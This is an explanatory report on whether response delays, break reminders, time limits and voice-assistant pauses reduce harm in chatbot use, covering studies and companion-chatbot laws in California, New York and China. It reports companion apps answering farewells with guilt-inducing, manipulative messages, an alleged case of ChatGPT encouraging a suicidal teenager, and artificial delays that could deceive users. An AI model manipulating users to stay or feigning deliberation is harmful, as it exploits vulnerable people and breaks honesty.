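The length of the delay had no significant effect on how people used the AI. They sent prompts, copied text and started new chats about as often when each answer took 20 seconds to start as when it took 2. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for the creative tasks and 5.1 for the advice tasks.

People rated the answers as more thoughtful when the delay was longer. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings were 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. People also found the answers more useful with a 9-second delay than with a 2-second one (6.44 against 6.19). According to the paper's abstract, they found the answers more useful with a 20-second delay too, but that difference was not significant. The delay did not significantly change ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding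 or trust, whether the answers met expectations, or how demanding people found the work.

These effects are small, and when people rate seven qualities, one or two ratings can differ by chance. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by seven. This raises the p-value for thoughtfulness from 0.007 to 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the one for usefulness from 0.028 to 0.196, so the usefulness result could easily be chance.

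Tan and colleagues asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it had affected their use of the AI and their opinion of its answers. Of these, 63 said it made little or no difference, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. One thought it was "gathering information to formulate a thoughtful response". Another 20 wondered whether something was wrong with the system or their connection, and 12 changed how they used the AI, for example by putting more into each prompt.

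Only five people, all with the 9-second delay, mentioned using the time to plan or reread something. More than eight times as many people believed the AI was thinking as reported thinking themselves. Others may have used the time well without mentioning it, since nobody asked them directly. Still, this is a poor result if a delay is meant to make users reflect.

### When a delay looks like careful thought

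A bare delay might therefore raise people's opinion of an answer without making them check it, so a wrong answer could seem more considered after a nine-second wait. This risk is not established, because Tan and colleagues did not test whether people caught mistakes, and ratings of trust did not rise significantly.

People have some reason to associate waiting with thinking, since some AI models do take longer because they work through a problem before answering. An artificial delay exploits that association. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately pace answers even when the model could respond faster. They also warn that this can amount to deception, and that novices may be especially likely to trust slow answers too much. They recommend explaining deliberate delays to users or letting users control them. A company could add the same nine-second delay to make its chatbot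 seem wise or to encourage users to reflect.

People don't always think better of a machine for taking longer. Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted algorithms' predictions less when they came slowly. They argue that people see prediction as difficult for humans but easy for algorithms, and so take effort as a sign of quality only in humans. Perhaps giving advice about a friend's career seems hard enough that people take a chatbot's slowness as a sign of quality too.

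The way an answer appears can matter much more than how long it takes. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. To save money, the site sometimes reused a model's stored answer when someone repeated an earlier question. It chose at random whether to show a stored answer, which filled the screen almost immediately, or a new one, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it.

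Stored answers were about 26 percentage points less likely to win a vote that wasn't a tie. Among 265 texts that received such votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once. Many of the repeated questions were short, such as one asking for the capital of France, so the effect may be different for more personal or demanding questions.

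Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did no better. Because some AI providers were busier on some days than on others, Chen and colleagues could compare similar answers that took different amounts of time. They estimated that doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. This suggests that extra waiting does little to make people favor an answer in ordinary use. It is compatible with the laboratory result, because Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, whereas a busy provider could slow the whole answer. Watching the text appear may make it easier to follow, or make it look as if more work went into it.

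Slower answers might also help by making conversations shorter. On compar:IA, doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from 23.1%. Later in the conversation, the estimated drop was about 2.6 points, from 51.2%. If that applied at every turn, an average conversation would have about a tenth fewer turns left. However, the estimate for later turns is smaller, and could be zero, when it is based only on how busy the providers were. People in an escalating conversation may also be much harder to put off than visitors to a comparison site.

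### Slowing a conversation by asking questions

A chatbot can also slow a conversation by adding messages instead of silence. İnan and colleagues divide positive friction in dialogue into five kinds of move:

| Move | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption reveal | States what it is taking for granted | "I assume you mean the center of town." |
| Reflective pause | Hesitates, or changes course | "Let me think" |
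| Reinforcement | Repeats something from its own earlier messages | Restating the dates before booking a room |
| Overspecification | Gives more detail than the user requested | Listing the hotel, rooms and nights when confirming a booking |
| Probing | Asks a question | "Which drawer should I open?" |

In one example, a booking assistant asks whether the user wants a room for three people for two nights from Thursday. Two messages later, it repeats those details and asks whether to book. The repetition takes a little time, but it gives someone who meant Friday a chance to notice the mistake.

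İnan and colleagues then had AI systems use three of the moves: revealing assumptions, overspecifying and probing. In 100 simulated travel-booking conversations, using all three raised the success rate from 56.4% to 62.8%. In simulated household tasks, such as finding and moving objects, asking questions raised the success rate from 51.5% to 59.0%. But using all three moves in these tasks lowered it to 46.1%, perhaps because the system used too many of its limited steps talking.

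The results cannot show that friction makes people think, because another AI model played the user. They are also not good evidence that slowness helps. The researchers left out reflective pauses, the moves that consist mainly of taking time, and the booking conversations averaged 4.8 turns both without friction and with all three moves. The systems probably did better because they found out more about what the user wanted, so a fast chatbot that asked good questions might do just as well.

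### Does the time help, or what people do with it?

In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues divided 479 people into five groups and gave one group more time when its members were most likely to need it. This group had 25 seconds for each prediction when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When the AI's confidence was low and its prediction was wrong, this group was right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36.4% in a group that always had about 18 seconds.

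Another group had the same 25 or 10 seconds but also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. They were right 43.8% of the time in those cases, a significant improvement. The extra seconds seem to have helped little unless people knew why they had them. But no group saw the confidence level without the extra time, so the confidence level alone may have been enough to produce the improvement. People working without AI still did much better in these cases, at about 62%.

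During the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, people had the photograph in front of them and a question they could answer themselves, and Buçinca and colleagues expected them to form a guess. The result therefore may not show that time alone can be enough. Park's participants also had something to estimate. Someone who asks a chatbot for a slogan has less to do while waiting, and no correct answer to compare the slogan with.

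People who take longer to read an AI's answer aren't necessarily thinking more critically about it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of presenting a language model's advice and found that people generally took longer when the answer was harder to extract. In one task, they spent nearly twice as long on advice that left the answer implicit as they had spent before seeing it. Presumably they spent some of that time working out what the advice was rather than judging whether it was right.

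A delay is therefore most likely to improve judgement when people have a question they can work on and enough information to form their own view. There is no good evidence that an empty wait for an open-ended answer improves judgement. Tan and colleagues suggest that an educational chatbot could ask users during the pause what they expect the answer to include. This seems more promising than showing only a pulsing cursor, but they did not test it.

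Even a good task might not help in the most worrying conversations. None of these experiments involved people who were distressed, furious or about to do something they would regret, and the tests with chatbots used text instead of live speech. Committing to an answer first also works best when the person's own answer is better than the AI's, as it often was for the meals that the AI got wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm that the neighbours are spying on them already has an answer, and writing it down during the pause might make them surer of it.

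## What pauses do chatbots and laws already impose?

The delays researchers have tested in chatbots last seconds and come before each answer. The pauses companies and lawmakers have introduced mostly come hours apart, and most are messages the user can dismiss. These pauses are meant to get people, especially minors, to spend less time with a chatbot or become less attached to it.

### What companies do

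When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's break reminders in August 2025, it did not say how long a session had to last before one appeared. The example it published had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither plainly offers a way to leave. That seems a missed opportunity, because an explicit way out worked better than anything else tested in the follow-up experiment to the one sec study.

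In September 2025 OpenAI added parental controls that let parents set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. This enforced pause is available only to families that link their accounts.

In December 2024, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced that it would notify users who had been in a session for an hour. In October 2025, while several families were suing it, the company announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end such chats for them by 25 November.

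In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a conversation after persistent abuse from the user, which is probably the closest thing to the automatic ending that Kristie Carrier wants. The user can start a new chat immediately. But Anthropic instructed the models not to use the feature when someone might be at imminent risk of self-harm, which is when Carrier wants conversations to end. Carrier worries about what the chatbot will write next, while Anthropic's instruction reflects a concern that an abrupt ending could leave a suicidal person alone.

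No company seems to have published figures on how its reminders or limits affect use, let alone harm, and no one seems to have published a trial of either in a chatbot. A simple pop-up stopped hardly any online gamblers, which is discouraging for reminders. A company with millions of users could find out within weeks how well its reminders work by withholding them from a small random group.

### Reminders every two or three hours

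California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026) that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Most stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

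As enacted, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a company that knows a user is a minor to show a clear notice by default at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The company doesn't have to stop the conversation, so the law doesn't enforce a pause. A teenager who has successfully lied about their age may never see the notice.

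New York's rule, in force since 5 November 2025, applies to users of all ages but does not mention breaks. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a company must tell users of an AI companion that they are not communicating with a human. The company must do this at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Governor Kathy Hochul's office presented this as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

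By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Only some require companies to repeat the disclosure during a long conversation.

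China requires reminders at a shorter interval. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 18, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a reminder for every two hours of continuous use. It must tell users to watch how much time they are spending, which is a little weaker than suggesting a break. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must also remind them prominently that an AI is generating the replies.

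China's rules require the two-hour reminder for anyone who uses the service continuously for that long. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* also describes it as applying at any age, but Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards dependent users.

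Even two hours may be too long to wait for a reminder. In *DelusionEval*, 350 extra messages of history made replies worse. If a user sends a message every 30 seconds and the chatbot answers each one, they will exchange that many in about an hour and a half. China's first reminder would arrive after 480 messages and California's after 720. The threshold in a real conversation could be higher or lower, since the researchers did not look for a safe length. Still, a three-hour reminder reaches only very long sessions, and someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night would never see one.

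### Does it help to be told that a chatbot is not human?

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker who supported the state's notices, argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human anyway. He says the reminder interrupts their growing attachment. On this view, the notice works even though most users learn nothing new from it.

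Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study relationships between people and chatbots, argue that the evidence does not support these reminders and that they could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because a person might judge them or repeat what they say, so reminding them that it is not human may not weaken their attachment. The reminders may also distress lonely users by pointing out that nobody is there. The researchers rely on studies of related questions and did not test the reminders themselves, so neither the benefit nor the harm has been proven.

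The notice that a chatbot is not human doesn't contradict the belief that it is conscious. Someone who thinks they have woken a new kind of mind already agrees that it is not human, and may even take the notice as support for their belief.

If Bores is right that the benefit comes from the interruption, the wording could change without losing that benefit. A notice that showed how long the user had been chatting and offered to end the chat would interrupt just as much. It would also avoid the risk that worries Campos-Castillo and Laestadius. California's notice comes closer to this because it mentions a break.

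### The case of Adam Raine

California's second law goes beyond reminders. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that Adam told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts over several months, and that it encouraged him, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

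OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its response to the lawsuit, it argued that he had misused the service and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides therefore accept that he discussed suicide with the chatbot, but they disagree about whether its replies contributed to his death and whether OpenAI is responsible. *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release about the law, says that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which is an allegation.

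As in Carrier's lawsuit, the main complaint is about what the chatbot wrote. A time limit would only have left less time for such exchanges, and a dangerous reply can come in the first ten minutes.

### One hour at a time, two hours a day

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law (SB 1119) on 10 September 2026, after it passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires companies that let under-18s use a companion chatbot to limit them by default to one hour in a single continuous session and two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

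| Rule | Who is covered | What the company must do | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's notices, from November 2025 | All users of AI companions | State that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours | Yes |
| California's SB 243, from January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours | Yes |
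| China's rules, from July 2026 | All users of human-like services | Tell users to watch their time, for every two hours of continuous use | Yes |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Minors, or everyone if the company does not determine ages | Limit use to an hour per session and two hours per day | Not unless a parent changes the limits |

The one-hour limit may be weaker than it looks, because the law doesn't define a session or state how long a child must wait before starting another. If a new session can start after ten seconds, the limit is little more than an interruption prompt. Norway's gambling regulator had a similar dispute with Norsk Tipping over what counted as an hour's play.

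The daily limit is harder to avoid within one service, but a child who switches between three companies' chatbots could chat for six hours a day without breaking any of the limits.

Adam's Law also changes what happens after a break. By default, a chatbot cannot carry information from a child's earlier conversations into new ones. If long histories weaken a chatbot's safeguards, this may do more good than the break itself, because the child comes back to a fresh conversation. However, 16- and 17-year-olds may be able to reopen the old conversation with its whole history. For them, a stored conversation they choose to continue does not count as memory, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile.

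The time limits have no stated exception for a child who is asking for help when the hour ends. But under the crisis protocol the law requires, a company that concludes a child is at real and immediate risk of suicide or self-harm must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. This is the part of the law most like the holds on suspicious payments from older people's accounts, where a call to someone the client trusted probably produced much of the benefit. China's rules are similar but cover users of any age. A company that detects a clear danger to a user's life must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

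Adam's Law may reduce protection in the short run. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour break reminder. The new limits start six months later. The repeal does not seem to be delayed, so California may have no compulsory break reminder for minors in the first half of 2027.

### Would a daily limit work?

The best evidence about compulsory daily limits for minors may come from video games. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common after the rule. The records did not show players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall in heavy gaming among children. Still, the result suggests that a legal limit may not change behaviour, especially when children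 can borrow an adult's account.

The Danish trial of the app one sec was more encouraging, but the teenagers in it had volunteered. Most of the children affected by Adam's Law will not have volunteered, and some will look for a way around it.

Neither study shows whether less time would mean less harm. The Danish teenagers spent about a third less time on social media, but their well-being did not change. A daily limit on chatbot use could also remove harmless conversations and leave the difficult ones, because it cuts whatever comes last. Suppose a teenager chats for three hours a day, two about homework and games and one about feeling hopeless. A two-hour limit would cut the conversation about hopelessness if it happened late at night, but if it happened straight after school, the limit would cut the games instead.

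Companies may soon have to produce better evidence of whether their safeguards work. Adam's Law requires independent audits of companion chatbots by 2029 and every two years after that. Auditors must report on any tests of whether a company's measures reduce the risks to children. Outsiders will see little of this, because companies have to publish only a high-level summary and the reports that reach the attorney general are confidential. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

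### Chatbots that make it hard to leave

A reminder to take a break works only if the user then leaves, and some chatbots have discouraged users from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered about two-fifths of them with emotionally manipulative messages. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

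The researchers then tried such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low starting point, since people normally write very little after a goodbye. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The participants had no long relationship with the chatbot, so the experiments do not show how long-term users of a companion chatbot would react.

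This evidence is more direct than any available on break reminders, because the researchers randomly varied what a chatbot wrote and measured whether people left. It also suggests a simple remedy. The chatbot can just reply "Good night", which adds no delay, needs no age check and takes nothing away from the user.

Some of the new rules address chatbots that discourage users from leaving. Article 19 of China's rules requires companies to provide an easy way to leave and to stop promptly when a user asks to, whether by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword. Companies must not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. SB 243 has no such rule, so under that law a chatbot could show the required break reminder and then plead with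 the child to stay.

New York has gone furthest in regulating what chatbots write to children. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which Hochul signed on 28 October, bans twelve "unsafe" features for under-18s from 1 January 2027. These include flattery, emotional appeals, claims to be human or to have human emotions, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. The law also bans a chatbot from using what a child has told it about their health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than twelve hours before. It sets no time limit and requires no break reminders, but leaves the existing three-hour notices in place.

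California limits both hours of use and content, while New York's newer law relies on content limits. The farewell experiments and the wide differences between models in *DelusionEval* give better reason to expect an effect from changing the replies than from limiting time. But it is easier to check whether a chatbot stopped after an hour than whether a compliment was flattery, since reasonable people may disagree about the latter.

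That is also the main criticism of New York's law in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum notes that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and illegal behaviour begins. Jim Steyer, who runs the watchdog group Common Sense Media, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country.

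### Age checks and other objections

The California lawmakers behind Adam's Law argue that technology companies put profit before children's safety and that the federal government has failed to act. Matthew and Maria Raine, who supported the law, said that companies had released powerful companion chatbots to children "with vastly inadequate protections".

Business groups objected to an earlier draft. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology trade group, said it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final law addresses some of these objections by repealing the overlapping rules and delaying audits for smaller companies. None of the objections is about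 whether time limits would protect children.

SB 243's reminder applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies little reason to find out. Adam's Law removes that loophole by making them either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. A company that chose the second option would have to limit adults to two hours a day until it knew that they were not children.

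Eichen and Leong explain that, for apps, companies will mostly rely on an age range supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. This is fairly unobtrusive, but a company may need another method when someone uses a chatbot in a web browser. California's proposed regulations allow age estimates from a face scan, government identification, or cryptographic checks that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but ticking a box is not enough.

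Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long objected to laws that require age checks, because the checks can take away adults' anonymity and create stores of sensitive data that criminals may steal. The objection is especially strong for chatbots because people tell them things they have told nobody else, and someone who must first show a passport may decide not to ask about their drinking or their marriage. New York's new law reduces the risk by making companies offer more than one way to check age, including one that does not depend on government identification or that preserves anonymity. Companies must also delete the age data after the check, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

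China's rules require a special mode for minors, with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Just Security reports that even with a national identity system, children can get round the checks by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

A rule can also lead companies to do much more than it requires, as happened in China. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health, although regulators can also suspend a service. Yet when the rules took effect, the country's two largest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down all user-created personas after about ten days' notice. Some users mourned companions modelled on dead relatives or partners, while some parents were relieved.

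ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. Many smaller apps kept running. If people moved to the smaller apps, the shutdown may have ended relationships on the most closely watched services, only for people to restart them on services that regulators find harder to supervise.

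## What changes when the conversation is spoken and live?

Nearly all the chatbot experiments so far involved typing. Yet more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Some only dictate messages and read the answers, but others hold live conversations. In a live conversation, the user has nothing to reread during a pause and can talk over a warning. Even a two-second delay, the shortest that Tan and colleagues tested with a text chatbot, is long enough to sound as if something is wrong.

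### Two seconds is a long silence

In conversation, people usually start speaking almost as soon as the other person stops. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, measured the turn gap, the silence between one speaker and the next, in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the gap after yes-or-no questions averaged 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. That leaves no time to compose an answer after the question ends. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* explains that people must predict what the speaker will say and plan their reply in advance.

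The average gap between turns depends on the language and on how researchers measure it. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* reports that English speakers averaged 236 milliseconds in the ten-language study but between 410 and 480 in others. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages that found an average of only 59 milliseconds. Speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, left about 750 milliseconds between question and answer, according to *Expanded transition spaces*. Two seconds is a long silence by any of these figures, and about ten times the 208-millisecond average.

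People also read meaning into gaps. Stivers and colleagues found that answers confirming what the questioner had asked came faster than answers denying it, so a delay hints at a no. In other experiments, people who heard a recorded conversation with lengthened gaps thought the speakers were less connected. Friends seem to mind long gaps less than strangers do, so someone who talks to the same chatbot every night might tolerate more silence than a new user.

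A user may speak again during a silent pause. *Whose turn is it anyway?*, a study of delays in video calls, found that speakers treated a late reply as a missing one. In all but three cases they gave the other person another chance to answer, for example by repeating the question or prompting them. A voice assistant that went quiet to let an angry user calm down might therefore prompt the user to repeat the angry sentence.

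*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of delays in spoken conversations with AI. In the study, 54 people at a university talked to nine virtual-reality characters while doing errands such as returning a shirt to a shop. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Afterwards, 31 people chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. About 18 people would have made each choice by chance.

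When nothing filled the wait, people also found the slowest characters less engaging and less competent than the fastest, and felt more uncomfortable talking to them. In the text experiment, a longer delay had made answers seem slightly more thoughtful. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a company can't assume that a delay will improve how people judge spoken answers because it did so for typed ones.

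### How a voice assistant decides when to speak

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system, in which several programs run one after another. A detector detects when the user has finished, usually from their silence. Another program then turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a final program reads it aloud. Maslych and colleagues' system, which ran mostly on a single local computer, took an average of 1.47 seconds to begin its reply. Users pressed a button to end their turn, so that figure doesn't include the time a detector would need.

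*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that if the detector guesses too early that the user has finished speaking, it cuts them off, and if it guesses too late, the reply feels sluggish. ChatGPT's next system, Advanced Voice Mode, replaced the three programs that ran after the detector with a single model that processes and produces sound directly. This saved time, but the model still had to wait for the detector, which could mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn.

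Newer models are full-duplex, meaning they process incoming speech while producing their own. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, the model itself determines many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or start another task, with no separate detector in the audio path. It can also say "mhmm" while the user is talking.

These models can reply at close to human speed. *Context Spanning* (2026) reports delays of 0.064 to 1.301 seconds for four systems on Full-Duplex-Bench, a standard set of test recordings. In *D2* (2026), three versions of a new model took 0.52 to 0.71 seconds, while an older design, BayLing-Duplex, took 5.57 seconds.

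But a fast model may start talking when the user has only paused to think. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that the benchmark includes recordings where the user pauses and the model should stay quiet. On the synthetic pause recordings, the three fast versions in *D2* took the turn between 75% and 81% of the time, compared with 28% for the slow BayLing-Duplex. The gap is large, but a few systems can't establish a general trade-off between responding quickly and waiting through pauses.

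A speaker's own hesitation matters for impulsive harm because it is a pause that nobody has to impose. Someone who begins "Tell her that I never want to" and then stops may be reconsidering, and an assistant that jumps in with a draft takes away that chance. Waiting longer doesn't require a warning or a lockout, and it seems technically possible. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. This is a customer's early result in a product announcement, which doesn't give the number of learners.

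### Checking a reply before the user hears it

A company that wants to check a reply for dangerous content has to decide whether the user waits for the result. Suppose that a voice system needs 0.3 seconds to notice that the user has finished, 0.3 seconds to start writing and 0.2 seconds to turn the first words into sound. It writes 200 characters a second and speaks 15, and each safety check takes 0.4 seconds. (All these figures are invented.) A 300-character reply then takes 20 seconds to speak. If the system checks the finished reply before speaking, the user waits

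0.3 + 0.3 + 300/200 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.7 seconds

instead of 0.8. The delay comes mostly from waiting for the rest of the text, so a faster check would help only a little. The alternatives trade silence against the risk of speaking unchecked words.

| What the system does | Silence before it speaks | What the user hears before the first check ends |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the whole reply, then speaks | 2.7 seconds | Nothing |
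| Checks the first 100 characters, then speaks while checking the rest | 1.7 seconds | Nothing |
| Speaks immediately and checks every 100 characters | 0.8 seconds | About 10 characters |
| Speaks immediately and checks only the finished text | 0.8 seconds | About 25 characters |

The third row resembles the default in OpenAI's developer guide, *Building Voice Agents*. The guide notes that speaking a reply usually takes longer than generating its transcript, so a check can often cut off an unsafe passage before the user hears it. In the example, the text is so far ahead of the voice that the user hears only the first few words. Those words can still matter, since "Yes, you should" is only 15 characters. Unlike a website, which can delete a sentence it has shown too early, a voice assistant can only stop and apologise.

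The text may not always be so far ahead. If a full-duplex model produces speech only as fast as the user hears it, the first 100 characters take almost seven seconds, and the user has heard all of them before the check starts. Uberti and Malkani also write that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate messages from the user and the assistant, although the two can overlap in a live conversation. The server has to work out who said what, and waiting for more certainty delays everything that depends on the transcript.

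Checking what the user said has a similar problem. In the older system that *Building Voice Agents* describes, the transcript of the user's latest words can arrive after the assistant has begun to generate its reply. Developers can make the assistant wait for a check to finish. For work that needs many approvals, OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends going back to the cascaded design, which can hold back all speech until the answer has passed its checks.

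The extra silence may bother people less than the human figures suggest. Maslych and colleagues found that people noticed the difference between 1.5 and 4 seconds, but their ratings of qualities such as engagement and competence did not differ significantly. The experiment could have missed modest differences. Still, a wait of 2.7 seconds when the conversation turns to suicide seems worthwhile if the check prevents even a few dangerous replies.

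### Ways to pause a spoken conversation

A voice assistant can slow things down in at least seven ways, and most of the evidence about them is indirect.

| Form of pause | Does it give time? | Does it give information? | Does it offer a way out? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Until the user speaks again | No | No | People dislike long delays; effect on harm unknown |
| A filler, such as "one moment" | A few seconds | Hardly any | No | Makes the wait feel shorter |
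| Slower speech | Spread over the whole reply | No | No | No good test of its effect on harm |
| A spoken check-in | A few seconds | Yes | If it offers to stop | Indirect, from gambling and phone apps |
| Reading an action back | A few seconds | Yes | Yes | Indirect, from simulated text bookings |
| Moving to a screen | As long as the user takes | Yes, and it stays visible | If it has a "stop" button | Indirect, from browser warnings |
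| Ending the call, with a later callback | Minutes or more | If the assistant explains why | The call ends anyway | No good test of its effect on harm |

People may also misread silence in an emotional conversation. Maslych and colleagues cite research in which people could take a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative response. Someone who has just confided a suicidal thought could easily hear such a pause as rejection.

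Fillers keep people in the conversation and make a wait less noticeable, so they are useful for covering the delay while a safety check runs, but a poor way to get someone to stop and think. In the virtual-reality experiment, a character that touched its chin and said a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see..." seemed quicker to respond after a delay of 4 or 6.5 seconds than one that stood silent. The filler did not significantly improve any other rating, and a loading icon with a processing sound did not significantly improve even perceived speed. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) found that fillers based on a character's behaviour made people look at its face more just before it replied and as it began.

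Slower speech avoids the awkward silence. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* includes an example instruction to speak at about half the usual speed without adding long silences. Suppose a reply takes 16 seconds at normal speed and the user then talks for 10 seconds. At half speed the reply takes 32 seconds, and the number of replies per hour falls from 138 to 86. In the earlier model of how agitation builds up over a long conversation, with the same 10-minute decay time, agitation just after each reply would level off more than a third lower.

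That calculation assumes the user keeps calming down while the assistant is speaking. If the assistant's words are the problem, hearing them slowly may be no better. Users can also interrupt or ask it to speak faster.

A spoken check-in is the voice version of an interruption prompt. The assistant might mention that the conversation has lasted two hours and ask whether the user wants to stop for the night. In the small slot-machine experiment by Kiyak and colleagues, players who had to answer questions about their gambling reported less dissociation than those who saw an ordinary pop-up. Answering aloud might have a similar effect. But a voice assistant has to tell the user how to stop, and the user has to remember it long enough to do it, whereas a screen can show "stop" and "continue" side by side for as long as the user needs.

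The user can also talk over the question. In OpenAI's Realtime system, which developers used before GPT-Live, speaking over the assistant normally cuts off its reply, and some versions then trim the stored audio to what the user heard. Developers can turn off this interruption, but then the assistant keeps reciting a crisis message while a distressed person tries to speak. GPT-Live is less predictable because instructions do not precisely control when it stops talking. If a message needs exact wording or verified delivery, OpenAI recommends that the developer's application control the playback.

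Even if the user hears a whole spoken message, they can't look back at it, which is a serious drawback for a crisis line's phone number. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message and show support resources as text. The user can return to the text, but someone talking through earphones on the way home may not take out their phone to see it. If they do look, a screen that blocks the conversation until they make a choice will probably work better than a card they can ignore, as blocking warnings did in browsers.

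Ending the call is the only one of the seven that reliably takes the user out of the conversation. OpenAI's system can end a voice conversation in what the company calls higher-risk cases. The launch announcement doesn't define these, and for self-harm it emphasises offering a crisis line. The user could presumably start another call or continue by typing, so the break would last only as long as they wanted.

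A scheduled callback might make ending the call feel less like abandonment. It would give the user a reason to wait and a chance to find out whether the urge had passed. A companion app could also use it to bring people back, so the time and purpose of the call would need to be clear. A call from a trusted person would more closely resemble the financial holds that seemed to protect older investors.

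Some voice calls already have a time limit for reasons other than preventing harm. The Realtime system limits each session to 60 minutes, though an application could start another immediately. GPT-Live can shorten the stored history of a long conversation and switch to a fresh copy of the model without interrupting the audio, which removes a point where a very long call might otherwise have stopped.

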